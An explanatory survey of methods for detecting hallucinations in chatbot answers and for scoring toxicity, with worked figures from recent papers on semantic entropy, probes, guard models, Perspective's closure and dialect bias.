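A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and the simplest confidence score multiplies these together. If the refund chatbot writes "within 90 days" as three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the product is 0.36. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so an answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.98, scores 0.13. Many systems therefore use the geometric mean, which is 0.71 for the short phrase and 0.98 for the long answer, or the lowest single probability.

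These scores take almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the probabilities, but a company that rents a model can use them only if the provider discloses the probabilities. The scores also mix uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about its wording. A model asked for the capital of France may put nearly all its probability on answers that mean Paris, but split it between "Paris" and "It's Paris".

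Another option is to ask the model how confident it is. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) tests two versions. In one, the model picks one of six confidence levels between 0 and 1. In the other, called P(True), the model classifies its own answer as true or false, and the score is the probability it assigns to the word "True". Each takes one extra call to the model. The first needs only the model's text output, while P(True) needs token probabilities.

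Some models state nearly the same confidence for every answer. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, reported the highest confidence for 97.7% of its answers on one test set, although only 57.2% were correct. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.70 for a score based on its token probabilities on the same questions.

### Agreement among repeated answers

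If a model hasn't learned the answer to a question, it may give a different one each time. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, therefore compares a response with several others generated by the same model from the same prompt. *SelfCheck-Eval* describes one of the simplest ways to compare them, which is to count how often each word appears across all the responses. A word that is rare in the other responses, such as a date that appears in none of them, makes the response more suspect.

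Counting words has the same problem as token probabilities, since two answers can mean the same thing in different words. Semantic entropy, from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compares meanings instead. The system asks the model the same question several times, with random variation in how it picks tokens. A second model then sorts the answers into clusters. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. If p is the share of answers in a cluster, the semantic entropy is:

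**−Σ p × ln(p)**, summed over the clusters

Suppose the refund chatbot answers a question ten times. Seven answers say that customers must claim before travelling, two say within 90 days, and one says within 30 days. The clusters contribute:

- 0.7 × 0.357 = 0.250
- 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.322
- 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.230

The total is about 0.80 nats, the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If all ten answers agreed, there would be one cluster with p = 1, and the entropy would be 0 because ln(1) = 0. If all ten differed, the entropy would be ln(10), or about 2.30.

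This version, which counts answers, needs only the text of the answers. Farquhar and colleagues also defined a version that weights answers by their token probabilities, and found that the two performed similarly. Both measure uncertainty about the question more than about the particular answer. The semantic entropy would be 0.80 whether the customer saw the "30 days" answer or the majority answer. A system can avoid this problem by measuring how many of the other answers agree with the one it will show.

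Generating the extra answers makes these methods computationally intensive. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that semantic entropy with ten samples takes 11 times as much computation as a single answer. In its tests on models that take both images and text, scores based on token probabilities had a higher AUROC than the methods that took 6 to 11 times as much computation.

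### Comparison with a source

A system that has a trusted document can check the response against it. An entailment model, usually much smaller than the chatbot's own model, takes a passage and a claim and estimates whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. For the refund chatbot, a passage that rules out refund requests after travel contradicts "you can claim within 90 days, even after travelling". A judge model can make the same estimate by following written instructions. The system can split a long response into claims, score each one, and use the lowest as the score for the whole response.

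Checking a response is fairly easy when the source contains the exact answer. To grade their tests, Chauhan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare short answers with reference answers. On a sample of 400, Gemini agreed with one human annotator 98.8% of the time and with another 96.2%, while the annotators agreed with each other 97.5% of the time.

Judging an answer is harder when the judge has to find the evidence. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web to check the names, dates and citations in long answers. On 100 passages into which they had inserted errors, Claude caught 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. They describe this kind of checking as too slow and expensive to run while a model is writing, because one sentence can contain tens of claims,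 each needing several searches and calls to a model.

### Classifiers on internal activations

As a model processes text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the token is part of a hallucination.

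Training one requires responses with the errors already marked. Obeso and colleagues used the labels from Claude and gave each detail the score of its highest-scoring token, because often only part of a detail is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the error may be only in the last two digits.

A trained probe adds very little computation and can score each token as the model writes it. But it needs access to the model's activations, which companies that sell closed models generally do not provide. One workaround is to feed the finished response to an open model and read that model's activations instead.

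| Method | What it needs | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the model | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | Text only; token probabilities for P(True) | Up to one more call |
| Agreement among answers | Text only | Often ten more answers, plus comparisons between them |
| Comparison with a source | Text and a trusted document or search engine | At least one call to a checker, often one or more per claim |
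| Classifier on activations | Activations, and labelled examples for training | Almost none after training |

### The original semantic entropy results

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. The models, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, are now several generations old. They generated one-sentence answers to trivia, general knowledge, biology and arithmetic questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for both a classifier trained on activations and entropy calculated from token probabilities without grouping by meaning.

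Semantic entropy's results were stable across model families and sizes, at 0.78 to 0.81. P(True) seemed to improve as models got larger, so Farquhar and colleagues suggested that it might become more competitive. Semantic entropy also needs no labelled examples, whereas the activation classifier was trained on them and did worse when new questions differed from its training data.

Some errors came from the clustering. One model, asked when a television service was launched, sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The clustering treated these as different meanings, so a correct answer looked uncertain.

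### When the model repeats its mistake

Suppose the refund chatbot's model was trained on many web pages stating that airlines accept bereavement claims after travel. Without access to the airline's own policy, the model might generate "within 90 days" all ten times. The semantic entropy would be 0, the same as for a correct answer repeated ten times, so the check would not flag the mistake. More samples would not help if the model kept generating the same answer.

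Farquhar and colleagues recognised this limit, saying their method targets only "confabulations", which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much the limit matters. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. They tested detectors separately on these errors and on errors that varied, using four models and two question sets.

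| Score | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe with a second model's activations added | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was often worse than chance at telling repeated errors from correct answers. Repeated errors have an entropy of about 0 by definition, while some correct answers vary a little, so they look less certain. The probes in the table were trained and tested on the same question set, and their scores on repeated errors were mostly lower when they were tested on a different set.

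A second model helps detect errors because models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This suggests that a company that checks answers by whether they agree should include answers from an unrelated model.

Repeated errors may also become a larger share of the total as models improve. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. An average AUROC doesn't show this shift. On science questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied and 0.46 for errors that repeated. If one error in five is a repeated one, the combined AUROC is 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.46, or about 0.80. If half are, the same method's combined AUROC falls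 to 0.67.

*The Detectability Gap* (2026) found a similar difference across 12 settings. Repeated errors were harder to detect, whether from agreement between runs or from a signal within a single run. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) argues that the two types also do different harm, since an answer that varies between runs hides the model's uncertainty from the user, while a repeated error spreads the same misinformation to everyone who asks.

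### Comparisons on newer models

The study by Chauhan and colleagues covers four models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro and GPT-4o and 4o-mini, on mathematics, factual questions, reading comprehension, code and long answers. These are the AUROCs for two of the models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and OpenR1-Math, a set of mathematics problems:

| Score | Gemini 2.5 Pro, facts | Gemini 2.5 Pro, maths | GPT-4o, facts | GPT-4o, maths |
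|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities (geometric mean) | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Stated confidence | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| P(True) | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Best trained combination | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Token probabilities worked well for GPT-4o but were barely better than chance for Gemini 2.5 Pro on factual questions. A check based on them could therefore lose most of its value if a company changed models. Semantic entropy fell to 0.57 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on reading comprehension, though it looks steady in this table.

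The combinations in the last row come from small classifiers that take all the other scores as inputs. The best of them beat the best single score in 30 of 32 pairings of model and dataset, though usually by only a few hundredths. Simple classifiers, such as logistic regression, reached most of that gain with 100 to 200 labelled answers. Combinations that used only text did nearly as well on short answers, so a company without access to token probabilities loses little.

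Combining scores improved calibration more clearly. Gemini 2.5 Flash's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.04 on one set of mathematics problems and 0.54 on SimpleQA. It answered 94% of the mathematics problems correctly but only 31% of the SimpleQA questions, so the error on mathematics was probably low only because the model was highly confident and nearly always right. The best combination had a calibration error of at most 0.06 in every setting. Chauhan and colleagues found that a combination usually carried over to a related dataset, but they did not test whether it carried over to a different subject or model.

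### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, so sampling them repeatedly takes more compute than it does for other models. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks, most of them multiple choice. They compared stated confidence, agreement among samples, and a plain average of the two. If two samples give the same answer, agreement is 1, and if their average stated confidence is 0.8, the combined score is 0.9.

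| AUROC | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Both combined, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Other science and technical subjects | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Humanities and other subjects | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Combining both signals over two samples worked better than using either one alone over eight. The two signals presumably catch different mistakes, since a model can state high confidence in an answer that it changes on the next attempt. Further samples brought only small gains outside mathematics. Performance in some subjects was well below average. In law, which is perhaps the closest subject to interpreting a refund policy, stated confidence from one sample had an AUROC of 0.57, and even the combined score with eight samples reached only 0.68.

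Stated confidence did much better here than in some other tests. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B, which isn't a reasoning model, answered questions about tables. Its assessments of its own answers had an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.57, while methods that compared several answers reached about 0.74 to 0.75. Reasoning may partly explain the better result here, but it doesn't guarantee a useful figure, since Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before answering and its stated confidence scored only 0.59 on SimpleQA.

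Some detectors score a response's reasoning as well as its final answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether they really assess the reasoning. One test replaces the final answer with the correct one, and the other deletes the steps that announce an answer. Both leave the rest of the reasoning unchanged, so a detector that assesses it should rank the responses much as before. Across five models and four benchmarks, the AUROC of several detectors changed sharply, which suggests that they had relied heavily on the final answer.

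This matters more to a company that shows users the model's reasoning and treats a good score as evidence that the steps are sound than to one that only wants to know whether the final answer is right. Zollicoffer and colleagues also built a simple detector that tracks features such as hedging words, question marks and the length of each step. It was the most stable detector under both changes and was competitive with the others on unaltered responses.

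### Long answers

A paragraph can contain thirty claims, some true and some false, so one score for the whole response is not very informative. Repeating the question is also less helpful, because two correct paragraphs about the same person may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues instead split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, turned each claim into questions, and measured semantic entropy on new answers to those questions. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

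Asking about each claim separately can also expose invented facts. *IUQ* (2026) reports that models invent facts to keep a long answer logically consistent. For example, a model may write a biography that describes someone's career coherently, but give conflicting answers when asked directly what that person's profession was.

A simpler approach is to sample several long answers and check how many of them support each claim. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, found that this did as well as or better than more complex ways of scoring claims, and that scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences. But when Chauhan and colleagues applied it to paragraphs about rivers and edible mushrooms, the AUROC was only 0.66 to 0.72. Scoring a paragraph of 32 claims against ten samples requires generating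 those ten extra paragraphs, making 21 calls to split and merge the claims, and running at least 320 comparisons.

Probes appear to do better than semantic entropy and take much less computation to run. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, Obeso and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.87 for a simple probe and 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. A probe that also made small adjustments to the model's weights reached 0.90. Probes trained on short answers did worse on long answers than probes trained on long ones. The comparison with semantic entropy somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on the same kind of labels that the test used, while semantic entropy had no training.

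### Activation classifiers and judge models

In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) compared judge models with classifiers that read the activations of every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and combined the results. On HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, the best classifier was right 93.8% of the time, compared with 65.2% for GPT-4o as a judge. On another benchmark, FAVA, the figures were 68.4% and 66.9%, a difference well within the margin of error.

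The large gap on HaluEval isn't a fair measure of the two methods, because the classifier trained on thousands of labelled HaluEval examples while GPT-4o had only a prompt. The published table also gives identical GPT-4o results for two different datasets, which may be a copying error. The comparison does show that a classifier can check responses accurately using a small model's activations when a company has many labelled examples that resemble its own traffic. The FAVA result suggests that even with training, the classifier's advantage over a judge can disappear on another kind of text.

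### Stopping an answer midway

Probes usually have to be retrained for each new model, which means labelling new responses. Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, built a detector that works on models it was not trained on. It uses attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. A model computes many of these maps, and the ones that help detect hallucinations may be in different positions in different models. LEMON is designed so that its score is largely independent of those positions.

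Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained LEMON on five models and tested it on a sixth, rotating until each of the six had been the test model. The task was to find the parts of a response that a supplied document didn't support. The average AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.60 for token probabilities and 0.51 for a probe moved from the training models to the new one. On ten further tests with new models and questions without a supplied document, LEMON averaged 0.68 and token probabilities 0.54. Probes trained for a particular model score higher, so a company that can afford to label responses may still prefer one.

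Because LEMON scores text as the model writes it, a system can stop the response when a hallucination becomes likely and show only the part before it. Bar-Shalom and colleagues measured this with a risk-coverage curve, where coverage is the share of text shown and risk is the hallucinated share of that text. In the example they describe in detail, Llama 2 13B answered questions from retrieved passages. Showing 90% of the text cut the hallucination rate by more than 43%, and 73% of responses appeared in full. LEMON had its highest AUROC on this combination of model and task, so typical gains would be smaller. Across all 18 combinations, the average area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) was 8.9 for LEMON and 12.3 for token probabilities.

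Monitoring increased text generation time on Llama 2 13B by 6% to 8%. The tests used only small open models, with at most 13 billion parameters. They did not examine whether a truncated answer is useful or safe to read. If the refund chatbot stopped after "You can claim the reduced fare", the customer might never see the condition that should follow.

### Faithful answers and true answers

An answer can match its source and still be false. Suppose the airline's policy page gives customers 90 days to claim, but the airline shortened the period to 30 days last week and has not updated the page. An entailment model would pass "90 days" and flag "30 days", even though 30 days is now correct. Comparing samples would not reveal the error either, because a model given the same page ten times will probably answer the same way each time. The system needs a second, more recent source to catch the error.

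Some benchmarks measure whether a response is faithful to a source, and others measure whether it is true. In RAGTruth, on which Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained LEMON, a hallucination is a claim that the supplied text doesn't support, even if it is true. SimpleQA supplies no text and compares answers with known facts. A high score on one is weak evidence about performance on the other, although LEMON's similar results on both kinds of test suggest that the two types of error produce some of the same patterns in a model's attention.

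Agreement measures whether the model's answer is stable, which is useful because unstable answers are often wrong, but it doesn't directly measure faithfulness or truth. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) separates errors that conflict with a supplied source from errors that conflict with established facts, and divides the factual errors into unstable and "stubborn" ones. Of the five methods, only comparison with an up-to-date policy tests the refund chatbot's answer against the airline's actual rules.

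### What the benchmarks leave out

The labels in these tests also contain mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 details in a set of answers are fabricated, and the judge used by Obeso and colleagues makes errors at the rates they measured. It would correctly label 81 of the 100 as hallucinations but would also mislabel 142 of the 900 genuine details. Nearly two-thirds of the details it labeled as hallucinations would then be genuine, and a perfect detector would be marked wrong for not flagging them. The actual labels may be more accurate than this. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample, but the sample contained only 50 details.

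Even short answers can be hard to grade. Chauhan and colleagues had two annotators check a sample of answers. The annotators agreed on every answer from SimpleQA but on only 92.5% of those from HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, probably because some of HotpotQA's reference answers were ambiguous.

Much of the evidence also comes from short questions that the model answers from memory. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the supporting passages because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. Many deployed chatbots retrieve documents, and the mistakes they still make may be of a different kind. The evidence is also limited to certain models. None of these comparisons includes the strongest systems of late 2026, and the differences between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o show that a result for one model may not hold for another.

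Models make far more errors on these benchmarks than most companies would tolerate. In the tests by Chauhan and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini got 92% of SimpleQA questions wrong, and about half of the claims in the long answers were false. Precision, unlike AUROC, depends on the share of answers that are wrong. If the scores of correct and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a check with an AUROC of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 5% catches about 32% of wrong answers. If 200 of 10,000 answers were wrong, it would correctly flag 65 and falsely flag 490, for a precision of 12%. An AUROC of 0.90 would raise the precision to only 19%. The hypothetical check in the earlier threshold example, which caught 90% of flaws at the same false alarm rate, would need an AUROC of about 0.98. Among the results above, only the two-model probe came close to that, and only on errors that varied.

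## Tests of toxicity scores

Toxicity classifiers are fairly good at separating open abuse from ordinary text. They do worse when the meaning depends on who is speaking, and their scores are often unreliable estimates of the probability that a text is toxic. Classifiers also differ widely in which mistakes they make, so a company's choice of classifier largely determines whether users see too many warnings or too few.

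### What a score of 0.7 means

For most of the past decade, the standard toxicity score came from Perspective API, a free service run by Google's Jigsaw unit. A developer sends it a text and gets back a number between 0 and 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that would probably make someone leave a discussion.

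The toxicity score estimates how likely a reader is to call a text toxic, and the model that produces it learns from people's ratings. Jigsaw had 3 to 10 people rate most of the comments in one public dataset. If 7 out of 10 raters call a comment toxic, a model might predict a 70% likelihood that someone will find it toxic, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*.

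A toxicity score reflects how likely readers are to find a text toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. A mild insult that nearly everyone finds rude can score higher than a veiled threat that half of readers miss. Raising the threshold limits flags to the texts that readers are most likely to agree are toxic, which may not be the most harmful. Perspective offers a separate score for severe toxicity.

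A toxicity score of 0.7 may not mean that 70% of readers would find the text toxic. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, had five trained annotators label 1,000 tweets sent to candidates in Britain's 2017 general election. Perspective ranked the tweets well, with an AUROC of 0.90, but a score near 0.7 corresponded to only about a 20% chance that most of the annotators would call the tweet toxic. If 70% of readers found a tweet toxic, a majority of five would do so about 84% of the time. Recalibration cut the average squared error of the scores from 0.25 to 0.06. Giving every tweet a score of 0.5 would produce an error of 0.25.

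The mix of toxic and non-toxic texts may explain part of the gap. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. If a score of 0.7 is the correct probability of toxicity for that mix, but only 2% of a chatbot's responses are toxic, the base-rate correction described earlier lowers the probability to about 4.5%.

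### From the word "unsafe" to a score

Perspective applies the same definition of toxicity for everyone, whereas a guard model can follow a written policy. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes one built at Meta. The model's input contains a numbered list of forbidden categories with descriptions, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's message or the chatbot's response. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the numbers of any categories the text violates.

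The score comes from the probabilities of that first word. Suppose the guard assigns 0.63 to "unsafe", 0.27 to "safe" and 0.10 to everything else. The score is the share that "unsafe" has of the two labels:

**0.63 / (0.63 + 0.27) = 0.70**

Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) does the same with "Yes" and "No". It scores each type of harm separately and uses the highest score as the overall score. *Granite Guardian* (2024) first adds up the probabilities of variants such as "yes" and "Yes", so that differences in spelling don't distort the score.

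Inan and colleagues altered some training examples so that the guard would follow the policy it is given. They deleted the violated category from the policy and changed the label to "safe". The same response can therefore get a high score under one policy and a low score under another.

A score of 0.70 from a guard also means something different from a 0.70 from Perspective. A majority of three raters decided each of ShieldGemma's labels, so a 2–1 vote and a 3–0 vote produced the same label. If 70% of readers would call a response hateful, a majority of three raters would do so about 78% of the time. An ideal score for the share of readers would then be 0.70, and an ideal guard score would be about 0.78.

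Neither number measures severity, but a judge model can grade it directly if its instructions include a scale. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), for example, uses a scale from 1 for step-by-step harmful instructions to 5 for a clear refusal.

Guards also tend to be overconfident. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks. When the guards classified responses, the best had an average calibration error of 0.11, and the other eight ranged from 0.18 to 0.28. The error also depended on which model wrote the response. Llama Guard 3's error was 0.17 on responses from Qwen and 0.37 on responses from Koala.

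Scores clustered near 0 or 1 make it hard to limit false alarms. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared eight classifiers when each could flag at most 5% of safe responses. GLM-5.3-Flash, a general-purpose reasoning model, had the second-best F1 at its default setting (81.3%) but caught only 48.3% of harmful responses under the limit. Most of its scores were extreme, so a threshold high enough to meet the limit missed many harmful responses. Iris Content Guard, which outputs 14 scores directly instead of writing a verdict, caught 93.2%. The test probably favoured Iris, because its developer, Reflection, wrote both the benchmark and the policy.

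### The rise and closure of Perspective

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017, after a surge in online abuse. By February 2021 it was processing 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021). Researchers built it into RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings used to test whether a model continues them with abuse, and into HELM, a broad benchmark of language models. This gave later researchers a reason to use Perspective too, so that they could compare their results with earlier ones.

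Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to measure online discourse and 29 to filter training data. Another 83 tested it or compared it with other classifiers, and 18 critiqued it.

Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every update or letting users choose a version. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 labels changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The number of prompts labeled toxic fell by 49%, although the text was the same. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 models in HELM's toxicity test.

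These updates could make a new model look safer than an old one when it wasn't. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a test that rescored GPT-3's original responses to toxic prompts. The average of the worst score for each prompt fell from 0.75, when RealToxicityPrompts came out, to 0.62. Anyone who compared a new model's scores with GPT-3's published ones would have credited the new model with an improvement that came from the scoring tool. An output check with a fixed threshold of 0.7 also flags a different share of responses after each update.

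A second problem was circularity, because some developers used Perspective to filter their training data and evaluators then used it to grade the resulting models. If Perspective wrongly rated a dialect as toxic, filtering removed text in that dialect from the training data, and a model that had learned to avoid the dialect got a better grade.

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool, and offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these to compare a new classifier with Perspective, but after the closure they will not be able to score a new model's responses with Perspective.

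### Safety-Flag

Guard models are among the likely replacements, and Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared four of them with six general-purpose models on the same texts. Hu took about 200 items from each of seven existing benchmarks, half harmful and half benign:

- BeaverTails has questions paired with answers, covering 14 types of harm.
- XSTest has harmless prompts that look dangerous, along with truly harmful ones.
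- Ethics has short descriptions of moral and immoral actions.
- WildGuard includes prompts designed to get around safety rules.
- Aegis has prompts and conversations labelled under a detailed safety policy.
- ToxiChat has offensive and inoffensive dialogue.
- ToxiGen has statements about social groups, many of them hateful without using a slur.

Each general-purpose model chose between flagging and not flagging, and Hu calculated its confidence from the probabilities of the two options. For the guards, Hu used their usual labels. The comparison of the two kinds of model leaves out Ethics because the guards' policies don't cover general immorality. The last column of the table is calculated from Hu's rates, assuming 2% of responses are harmful.

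| System | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Calibration error | Precision at 2% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models (average) | 0.329 | 0.182 | 0.205 | 5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.048 | 0.345 | 0.155 | 22% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.038 | 0.502 | 0.178 | 21% |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.131 | 0.109 | 0.092 | 12% |
| Aegis 7B | 0.187 | 0.167 | 0.076 | 8% |

The general-purpose models raised many false alarms. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma raised few, but Llama Guard 3 missed a third of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed half. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses on BeaverTails were outside its scope. WildGuard had the lowest miss rate in the table, but its training data overlapped with the benchmark of the same name, as did Aegis's.

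Suppose a warning system checks 10,000 responses, of which 200 are harmful. With the general-purpose average, it would miss 36 harmful responses and attach about 3,220 warnings to acceptable ones, so users would soon have good reason to ignore the warnings. With Llama Guard 3, it would miss 69 harmful responses and attach about 470 warnings to acceptable ones. The general-purpose profile would be the better choice only if a miss did more than about 84 times as much harm as a false alarm.

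With ShieldGemma, the greater danger is that users may take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety. It would leave 100 harmful responses unmarked. About 1% of the responses without a warning would therefore be harmful, so the check would only halve the 2% risk users would face without it.

The six general-purpose models behind the average differ widely. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of benign items across all seven benchmarks, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% but missed 54% of harmful ones. Without Llama-3.1-8B, the average false alarm rate in the table would be about 0.23. All six are small open models, now several generations old. Hu also ran the newer gpt-5.4-mini for reference, and its rates of 0.097 for false alarms and 0.194 for misses were closer to a guard's.

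The profiles also depend on the prompt. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", Llama-3.1-8B's false alarm rate on XSTest fell from 0.97 to 0.33. In 4 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the swap changed which kind of error was more common. A company that uses a general-purpose model as a check should therefore test the exact prompt it plans to use.

Much of Safety-Flag consists of users' prompts and human-written or synthetic statements, but an output check scores a chatbot's responses. Systems could rank differently on such responses.

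### Leaving uncertain cases to a person

Instead of forcing a decision on every text, a check can abstain when its confidence is low and pass the text to a human reviewer. Hu measured the error rate on the texts that the six general-purpose models would still decide themselves:

| Model | All texts | Most confident 80% | Most confident 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
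| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

The error rate of Qwen2.5-7B, the sixth model, fell from 20.5% to 8.4% at half coverage. Abstaining reduced errors for every model, but OLMo was still wrong on about a quarter of the texts it was most confident about. Reviewers who saw only its uncertain cases would miss those mistakes.

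Temperature scaling cut the models' calibration error to between about a third and a sixth of its original size, but it couldn't improve these results because it doesn't change the order of the scores. The models' token probabilities were less well calibrated than the confidence they stated in words, but were better at picking out the texts to review for all six models. Agreement among five repeated answers was the worst at this.

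Sending half of all texts to a person is too expensive for most chatbots. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for prompts in Bangla, uses two thresholds to send fewer. It refuses a prompt if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43, and sends it for review if no label has a probability above 0.55. A check on responses could use the same rule but show a milder caution instead of sending the response for review.

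### Dialect and reclaimed words

Some false alarms mainly affect particular groups of speakers. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, describes work from 2019 in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. When the researchers told annotators a tweet's likely dialect, the annotators were less likely to call it offensive, which suggests that the bias came partly from the labels. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, gave text in African American English scores 1.8 times as high on average as text in Standard American English. A single threshold would probably produce more false alarms for speakers of the dialect.

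Words for identities can have a similar effect. According to a slide from Jigsaw, a naively trained model gave "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a toxicity score of 0.82. The word "gay" appears mostly in insults in such a model's training data, so the model associates the word itself with toxicity.

Reclaimed slurs are harder to score because the same word can express solidarity or contempt. *SLAyiNG* (2025) reports that one classifier flagged 7.8%, and another 31.2%, of queer slang examples that all annotators had classified as harmless.

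Members of the same community disagree about reclaimed slurs. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 Black, LGBTQIA+ and female annotators about 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs that their communities have partly reclaimed. Agreement was between 0.06 and 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores matched the annotators' judgments better when the annotators assumed that the author was from outside the community.

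Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, used the same posts to test four guard models and four general-purpose models. None reliably matched the annotators, and all did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. Only the systems that take their policy from the prompt could be steered. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. But the annotators barely agreed with one another, which limits how well any classifier could match them. The test also counted every "unsafe" verdict from Llama Guard 3 as a judgment that the slur was derogatory, even if the post broke some other rule.

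Most of this evidence comes from social media posts. The refund chatbot will rarely use a slur or write in dialect on its own, but it may do so when it quotes, translates or summarises what a customer wrote.

### Harsh words without harm, and harm without harsh words

Quotation causes false alarms because reports of an attack and replies to it can repeat its words. Hartmann and colleagues cite work in which Perspective labelled replies to hate speech as hateful. If a customer asks the refund chatbot to summarise an abusive email from an employee, an accurate summary might get a high toxicity score.

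Medical and historical text raises the same problem. ShieldGemma's written policy permits anatomical terms, sex education, and violence in a historical or educational context. The guard may not apply these exceptions, since the tests on reclaimed slurs suggest that a written definition may change few decisions. In an example from Maiorova and Hadi P, a comment comparing present-day deportations with those to Auschwitz scored 0.6. Hu's six general-purpose models had false alarm rates ranging from 9% to 97% on XSTest, where harmless prompts contain alarming words.

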